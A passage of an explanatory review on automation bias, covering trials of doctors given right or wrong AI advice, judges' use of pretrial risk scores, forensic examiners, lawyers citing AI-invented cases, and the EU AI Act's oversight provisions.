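The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. Each diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a piece of advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Everyone saw the advice along with the case, so the study had no diagnoses made without it.

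Diagnoses were more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, by about 40% for radiologists and about 38% for the other doctors. The label made no measurable difference to accuracy in either group. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice from a source that seems competent. However, the experiment cannot show that doctors follow machines and colleagues for the same reasons. A paragraph of advice from a human expert may also be more persuasive than a real system's score.

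Gaube and colleagues suspect that seeing a diagnosis at the start anchors doctors, so they look for features that fit it. Two of the X-rays on which wrong advice did a lot of harm support this, because their abnormalities were in places doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors who ask a colleague for advice have usually examined the case first, so advice that arrives automatically may do more harm even if it is no less accurate.

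About 28% of the radiologists got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible, but these results give little reason to think radiologists differ in susceptibility. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. Equal susceptibility also fits the finding that none of the personal characteristics the experimenters measured predicted susceptibility.

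Doctors may also follow advice because of how a disagreement would look later. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung-cancer detection, wrong AI results influenced radiologists less when they were told the results would be deleted than when told the results would stay in the patient's file. A human colleague's written opinion might have the same effect.

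### Trials with language models

Language models can explain a suggested diagnosis in fluent prose, so a doctor has to judge the explanation as well as the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of what happens when the answer is wrong, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

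Half of the doctors could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult a version with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and the doctors could also use conventional reference sources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial did not require doctors to record their own diagnosis before consulting the recommendations.

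Doctors who were offered the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors did not affect performance in those cases, the loss in the other three would be about twice as large, or roughly 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in first-choice accuracy. Some doctors never consulted the flawed advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger still. As Sánchez points out, all participants had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not fully protect them, but it does not show whether training helped.

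Like the mammography experiment, the trial compares wrong advice with better advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without a model. It also took place in Pakistan, and all its participants had training in AI. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model and conventional resources scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%. The model by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

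Scores from the two trials are not comparable, because doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in the first and 71.4% in the second. The difference between 73.3% with flawed advice in the first trial and 42.6% with no advice in the second therefore doesn't show that flawed advice is better than none.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found almost no benefit. In it, 50 doctors worked through cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently left much good advice unused, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or stuck to their first impressions. The Pakistani doctors may have gained more because they had learned how to use a model, or because their unaided scores left more room for improvement.

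#### A system that made its own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) instead used a system that made its own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the doctors had no help, not even a reference book. The assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors could not see them.

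The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which it was visible. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these, or 57%. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 cases, or 40%. Seeing the advice can account for only the difference of about 17 points, and with so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to the assistant.

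The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. Their first choice was correct in 56% with it and 51% without, a difference too small to be conclusive. In the easiest quarter of cases, they did slightly worse with the assistant. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and doctors in normal practice can usually look things up, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

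Newer models have so far been used mainly in trials of remedies for automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases, but both groups received the errors because the trial was testing a remedy, not the effect of the errors themselves.

Records from real practice are much larger but harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary-care consultations in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and any diagnosis on its list 84.2% of the time. Nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI too much or too little without knowing what they would have chosen on their own and who was right.

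### What a net effect requires

Whether advice helps overall depends on how much doctors gain when it is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often each happens. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy from right advice, and *h* the loss from wrong advice, with both compared to how the doctors would do alone. Then:

net effect = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

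The advice improves accuracy if *e* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

Dratsch and colleagues' results give the sum of *g* and *h* for inexperienced radiologists (59.9 points), but not either figure separately. The table shows how much the two figures depend on the missing unaided accuracy.

| Assumed accuracy without advice | Net effect if 30% of advice is wrong | Net effect if 5% is wrong | Advice helps if its error rate is below |
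|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.7 points | +16.7 points | 33% |
| 70% | −8.3 points | +6.7 points | 16% |
| 78% | −16.3 points | −1.3 points | 3% |

The same experiment is therefore compatible with advice either helping inexperienced radiologists a great deal or harming them, even at an error rate of 5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations also reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, although this figure probably refers to the odds rather than the probability.

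The calculation also assumes that wrong advice does the same harm whichever cases it concerns. Cusacovich and colleagues' data suggest otherwise. If a first diagnosis was correct whenever it matched correct advice, their counts imply the following:

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis correct when the suggestion was hidden | Correct when it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
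| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The assistant tended to be wrong in cases that the doctors also found difficult. This limits the harm, because wrong advice can only spoil a diagnosis that would otherwise have been right. When researchers plant errors in cases that doctors would usually get right, the advice can do more damage than a real system's mistakes would.

In these data, *g* and *h* are both about 18 points, so the assistant would improve first diagnoses as long as it was wrong less than about half the time. The doctors seem to have moved towards right and wrong suggestions about equally. They benefited because the assistant was right more often than not, rather than because they could tell when it was right. The estimate of *h* is very rough because it rests on only 20 correct diagnoses.

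#### Error rates in use

A system's overall error rate can be misleading, because doctors respond to particular outputs. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes an independent test in which the system missed two thirds of the cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors would have been right to doubt most of the alerts, but if they had taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, they could have missed most of the sepsis cases.

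In the eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points for cancers the AI missed. If software misses 10% of cancers, readers would miss about 3 more in every 100. To offset that, the software's prompts would have to raise detection of the other 90 by about 3.6 percentage points.

Comparing what happens to patients is the most reliable way to find the net effect. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

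These results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the software. Some radiologists may well have over-relied on it, but the harm was smaller than the benefit. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. It tested one system in one national programme, so its results may not hold in a hospital that buys a worse system or gives its radiologists less time.

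### Whether experience protects

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, more experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but experience made little difference when they were right. Even the most experienced gave a wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice would lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

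A newer study found that wrong advice had almost no effect on more advanced doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were deliberately wrong. The residents saw the estimates from the start, and none worked without them.

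Residents in their first three years recommended the correct next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. For malignant cases, a wrong estimate reduced the figure from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year hardly changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%. Their median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior residents. The senior residents could therefore tell which estimates to believe, and were not just more sceptical of AI.

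They may have found this easier than they would in a clinic. The cases were written reports, so someone else had already described the images, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, two radiologists jointly decided the correct answers. All the senior residents had also completed a dedicated period in breast imaging, so the benefit may come from that training rather than from years of practice.

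In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted wrong advice less often than the other doctors did. Among the radiologists, years of experience predicted better diagnoses overall but did not predict who would be misled. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most prone to override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. The experienced pathologists who relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, as do the radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

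Experience could protect doctors by helping them recognise bad advice or by making them ignore advice in general. Only the first is clearly an advantage. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare how doctors at each level of experience perform alone, with right advice and with wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists nearly matched the most experienced when the suggestions were right. If they would have done much worse alone, their greater tendency to follow advice would explain both why they gained more from right suggestions and why they lost more from wrong ones.

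Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped weaker doctors most. It raised top-three accuracy by about 35 points among the quarter of doctors who had done worst without it, and made no clear difference to the best quarter. Some of this pattern would arise by chance, because a doctor who had bad luck in the unaided consultations would count as weak and then seem to improve with help.

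### Whether routine use weakens unaided skill

Experience can protect doctors only if they keep the skills it gave them. Bainbridge's warning about operators who no longer practise also applies to doctors, since one who can no longer find a tumour alone is less likely to notice that the software missed one. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen raises this rate. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

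Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without the software before and after four Polish centres introduced it into routine practice. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of its earlier level.

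van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the first real-world documentation of deskilling caused by AI. That goes further than the evidence. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, and Sánchez points out that a trend over time, a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The mix is a particular concern, because once the software was in routine use, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from those they examined before.

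The statistical uncertainty may also be larger than the published range for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points. That range is almost exactly what results from treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, and some are probably much better at finding adenomas than others. If the better ones performed a smaller share of the unaided examinations in the second period, the overall detection rate could fall without anyone's skill declining.

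Even if the software did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to a screen that prompts them and searched less carefully when it didn't. Such a lapse in attention might disappear after a few weeks without the software. The study cannot distinguish forgetting from inattention, and it does not show how long the effect lasts.

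A loss of unaided skill would also inflate estimates of how much the software helps. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use the software, 35% while using it, and 22% when it is later switched off. Comparing the last two figures suggests a benefit of 13 percentage points, but detection has risen only 7 points from the original 28%. The other 6 points make up for the skill the doctors lost. Patients would be better off than before as long as the software was available and working, but worse off whenever it failed.

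A better test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. Testing them again after a period without the software would show whether any loss of skill lasted.

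## Judges, lawyers and forensic examiners: how far they follow algorithms and why

Judges rarely get the kind of check that a biopsy gives a radiologist, which can show whether she was right about a tumour whichever way she decided. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended, so researchers can count outcomes only among the people judges released. This is called the *selective labels* problem.

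Suppose a risk score predicts that half of a group of 100 defendants will reoffend if released. A judge releases 40 of them, and 10 reoffend. The score may have overestimated the risk, or it may have been right and the judge released lower-risk defendants, in which case 40 of the 60 she jailed would have reoffended. Court records can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

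Judges also have aims other than prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, point out that a sentence usually reflects retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge may therefore agree with a score's prediction and still depart from the score. What someone deserves is even harder to check than a prediction, because no later event reveals it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. An appeal court can overturn a sentence, but its decision is also a matter of judgment.

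### Judges and risk scores

Most field evidence about judges comes from the United States, where many courts give judges a risk score for bail decisions. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record. It rates the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most such tools are older statistical formulas rather than machine-learning systems.

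In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge could either release each defendant without a deposit or require cash bail.

Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem by letting researchers measure the change in errors without knowing the total. Nobody can count the harmless defendants who had to post bail, but two large random groups should contain about the same number of harmless people. If a judge releases 15 more harmless people without bail in the group with scores, the judge must have required bail from about 15 fewer. If the judge also releases five more people who go on to reoffend, there are ten fewer errors overall.

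Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not measurably change how accurately the judge classified defendants. Following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a larger trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from files containing the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and any criminal history they looked up. In about half of the cases, the file also contained the PSA. The counts in the two papers imply that judges went against the recommendation this often:

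| Recommendation and decision | Score hidden from judge | Score shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release recommended, cash bail required | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County: cash bail recommended, defendant released | 57% | 48% |
| Utah: release recommended, cash bail required | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: release not recommended, defendant released | 15% | 16% |

When shown the score, the Dane County judge rejected almost half of the harsh recommendations, and Utah judges rejected nearly three quarters of the lenient ones. They relied little on the score, and in both places they mostly departed from it in the direction they already favoured.

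In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the PSA in about 76% of cases when the score was shown and in 70% when it was hidden. Seeing the score therefore accounts for only about six percentage points of the agreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the trial followed the PSA 70% of the time, but most of that agreement did not depend on seeing the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence on judges "does not suggest over-reliance". That fairly describes the averages, but judges may still over-rely on algorithms in particular cases. When the PSA recommended cash bail in Dane County, showing the judge the recommendation raised the share of defendants who had to pay from 43% to 52%. Some of those extra bail decisions may have been mistakes, since the PSA recommended bail too often. The judge also became more lenient when shown a recommendation for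 release, so the overall bail rate stayed at about 25%.

The trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found tentative evidence, from preliminary data, that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. This is another example of how a small average effect could hide larger effects in opposite directions.

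#### Good reasons to depart from a score

A judge who gives the PSA little weight isn't necessarily under-relying on it. Much of the information used to calculate the score is already in her file, so the score may add little, just as an AI reading of an X-ray may add little when the radiologist has read the same X-ray.

The predictions are also only modestly accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If one defendant later misbehaves and another doesn't, such a tool gives the first a higher risk score roughly two times in three.

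Imai and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge doesn't intervene, not whether intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. Both get the same score, but bail protects the public only in the first case, so a judge who sees the difference should treat the two defendants differently.

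Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without it under many assumptions about the harm of crime, the harm of bail, and regret over bail that proved unnecessary. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA tend to look, because it made Utah's judges more lenient. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could reach a different conclusion from the same cases.

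#### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to recommend which nonviolent offenders could safely avoid prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off for this recommendation. The two groups are much alike, so any sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

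Judges paid attention to the score but diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders didn't change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. The judges' departures from the tool look more like a disagreement about punishment than a failure to understand the score. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the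 tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

Other departures are harder to defend. In courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Something similar happened with bail in Kentucky, where, according to Stevenson (quoted in The Intercept, 2020), judges took a "moderate risk" label to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. If so, judges were using the score selectively.

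Some judges have useful information that a tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova and others of 62 judges, a minority of whom made better bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

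Judges rely little on scores, but they do follow some other advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. One possible reason for the difference is that judges work with the same prosecutors repeatedly.

### Forensic examiners and the order of candidates

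When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can compare it with millions of stored prints and return a ranked list of the most similar. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger. The order of the list is a kind of recommendation, even though the list contains no explicit instruction.

Itiel Dror and colleagues tested the effect of the order of candidate prints in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to wrongly declare a match with a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

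The order could have this effect in at least two ways. An examiner who expects the match near the top may look less carefully at later candidates, which is a failure to check. The examiner may also need less similarity to accept the first candidate than the tenth. In that case the examiner looks at both prints, but the ranking changes how similar they seem or how much similarity is enough.

Examiners can reasonably give the top candidate a higher prior probability if the computer usually ranks the true match first. Dror and colleagues had moved the matches in the list, so the order was less informative than examiners had reason to expect. But if an examiner calls an ambiguous print a match partly because the computer ranked it first, a court that hears about both the ranking and the examiner's opinion may count the ranking twice.

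A large database also makes resemblance less convincing. Suppose a smudged print shows features that one finger in a million would share by chance. If detectives already suspect someone for other reasons and that person's finger matches, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But a search of 50 million fingers will find about 50 that match by coincidence. Even if the true source is also in the database, bringing the total to about 51, a candidate picked on the shared features alone has only about a 2% chance of being the right one. The examiner needs further detail to tell the candidates apart, which is difficult because the computer selected them for their similarity to the smudged print.

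Newer experiments on face matching have found both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock asked people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and gave them the decisions of a simulated system that was over 90% accurate. The system's help made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people usually judge correctly without help, and overruled many of its correct decisions.

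This resembles the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues measured. But the participants weren't trained forensic examiners and judged one pair at a time, so the experiments don't show how a specialist would treat a ranked list.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

The clearest legal examples of over-reliance involve language models that invent court cases. In June 2025, the Divisional Court in London dealt with two incidents of suspected AI misuse together, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the second, a claim for damages against two banks, the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself using AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. The court emphasised that lawyers who use such tools have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative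 sources.

When lawyers cite nonexistent cases supplied by a model, the problem is mainly a failure to check, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. A lawyer who searches a legal database and can't find the case has little left to weigh, and few seem likely to cite it anyway because they trust the model more. Base rate neglect also explains little here, since a lawyer can check whether a case exists without estimating any probabilities.

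Skipping the check is also hard to defend as a way to save time, since a search takes a minute or two and an undetected fabrication could mislead the court and end the lawyer's career. Bail judges cannot make a similar check, because no database shows whether a defendant will reoffend, yet they often depart from their tools' recommendations. One possible reason is that a judge would reach a decision without the risk score, and the score can conflict with it, whereas a finished legal argument replaces work the lawyer would otherwise have to do.

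The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* relied directly on his client rather than on a machine. The invented cases may have been more convincing because a person had passed them on, and the solicitor may have assumed that the client had checked them. Skitka's paired students may similarly have left the checking to each other.

Court rulings cannot show how often lawyers fail to catch citations invented by AI. They cover only cases in which an opponent or a judge noticed the false citations, and omit those in which the lawyer checked every citation and deleted the false ones.

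### Following a recommendation for protection

A judge can follow a risk score's recommendation without believing it, because only one of her two possible mistakes is visible. If she releases someone against the recommendation and that person commits a murder, newspapers may ask why she ignored the warning, but nobody will ever know if she jails someone who would have been harmless. The selective labels problem therefore affects judges' incentives as well as research.

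The economists Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their model, a recommendation changes what the decision-maker wants as well as what they believe, whereas in most models of advice it changes only beliefs. The recommendation becomes a default, and the decision-maker faces a penalty for departing from it. The penalty may come from an institution, such as the risk of an audit, or from the person's own dislike of losses relative to the default.

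A simplified version shows how this works. Let *p* be the judge's probability that a defendant will reoffend, after she has taken the score into account. Suppose she gives releasing a dangerous person and jailing a harmless one a cost of 1 each, so that she should release anyone whose risk is below 50%. Now suppose she will also suffer a personal cost of *k* if she releases someone against the recommendation and that person reoffends. She will release only if:

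*p* × (1 + *k*) < 1 − *p*

If *k* is 1, the threshold falls to about 33%. The judge will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 40%, although she would have released him at the same estimated risk if the system had made no recommendation.

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If it halves the blame the judge would receive for a release that goes wrong, she will release defendants with a risk of up to about 67%. She may seem to over-rely on the system in both directions even though she has read all the evidence and estimated the risk perfectly. In that case, training her in probability would not change her decisions.

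Evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges do respond to such protection. Algorithmic predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But Kentucky added recommendations to a bail system that already used predictions, so Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, could study the effect of the recommendations separately. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

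Albright considers this consistent with the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for their mistakes. Alternatively, judges may have learned from the recommendations how much risk the state considered acceptable. A judge who adjusted her decisions for that reason would be deferring to a policy rather than protecting herself.

Stevenson and Doleac found a similar puzzle in Virginia. The state designed its risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences became shorter after it was introduced. Judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for not releasing someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as one possible explanation, that a low score gave judges a "political shield".

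In other places, judges face little consequence for departing from a score. The Intercept reports that Kentucky had no penalties for ignoring scores and no oversight of how judges used them, and that more than half of the tool's initial benefit had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. Such a penalty would probably make judges follow the scores more often, both when their own judgment is wrong and when it is right.

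Researchers could separate mistaken belief from self-protection by asking judges for a probability estimate as well as a decision. If the recommendation changes the decision but not the estimate, the judge is probably responding to the consequences of disagreeing with it. Researchers could also vary whether anyone will later see that the judge disagreed, as the pilot study of lung-cancer detection did with radiologists.

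### Automation bias in European law

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but according to Barot, they systematically relied on the score and never contested it, so the court treated the score itself as a fully automated decision. The court could rule without finding out whether the employees trusted the score, feared the consequences of departing from it, or had no time to examine it.

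The EU's AI Act goes further by naming a psychological cause, automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and it obliges providers, the companies that develop the systems, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this possible tendency. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name one.

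These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in courts and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

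#### Who has to prevent the bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the court, hospital or company that uses the system. A provider can change the interface and write the instructions, but it can't control an official's caseload or whether her superiors will punish her for disagreeing with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that organisations using the system should share the duty, because Article 26 already requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

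Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply just by adding a sentence to the manual, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail, yet most still followed some of its wrong instructions, which is good reason to doubt that awareness alone is enough.

Article 14 may also encourage the opposite error, under-reliance. If only over-reliance can lead to a fine, a provider has an incentive to make users doubt the system even when it is right. Needless overrides would then harm the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this because they considered human error more tolerable than letting a machine take over the decision.

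#### How anyone could prove it

To enforce the duty, an authority may have to show that automation bias occurred. A single bad decision is weak evidence, since a careful official will sometimes accept wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the official was told about the bias and check the timing of her decisions for signs of inattention. For example, approving a file after four seconds would suggest that she had not considered it carefully.

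The experts would also need to know what the unbiased decision was, which isn't always possible. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider defines fairness as selecting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, it fails this test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But a recruiter might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold. Whether she was wrong to agree with the system would then depend on which standard of fairness was used.

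A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that the official relies too much on the system either, because she may have reached the same conclusions independently. An authority would need to know what evidence she had, whether she looked at it, and how she decides similar cases without the system. Few organisations keep records of all this.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. The legal duty could then keep up with the evidence, but companies would have to comply with a standard whose central term researchers still define in conflicting ways. The standard would at least have to specify which errors count as automation bias and what reliance should be compared with.

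## What reduces over-reliance, and what that shows about its causes

Finding out what reduces automation bias helps test explanations for it, because different causes call for different remedies. If doctors over-rely on software because checking takes too long, a quicker check should help. If they check but trust the software more than their own findings, they need reasons to doubt it. If they combine the evidence badly, they need help with the calculation.

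Interventions to reduce over-reliance have had mixed results so far. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six in which it had no clear effect.

### Deciding or waiting before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead adopt a general rule about whether to follow the system. They borrowed the *cognitive forcing function* from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. It should help most when the system is wrong, because that is when a general rule of following it fails.

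In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. Their task was to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, and in the rest it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

Some participants immediately saw the recommendation and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or had to click a button to see it. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient.

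| Meals | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

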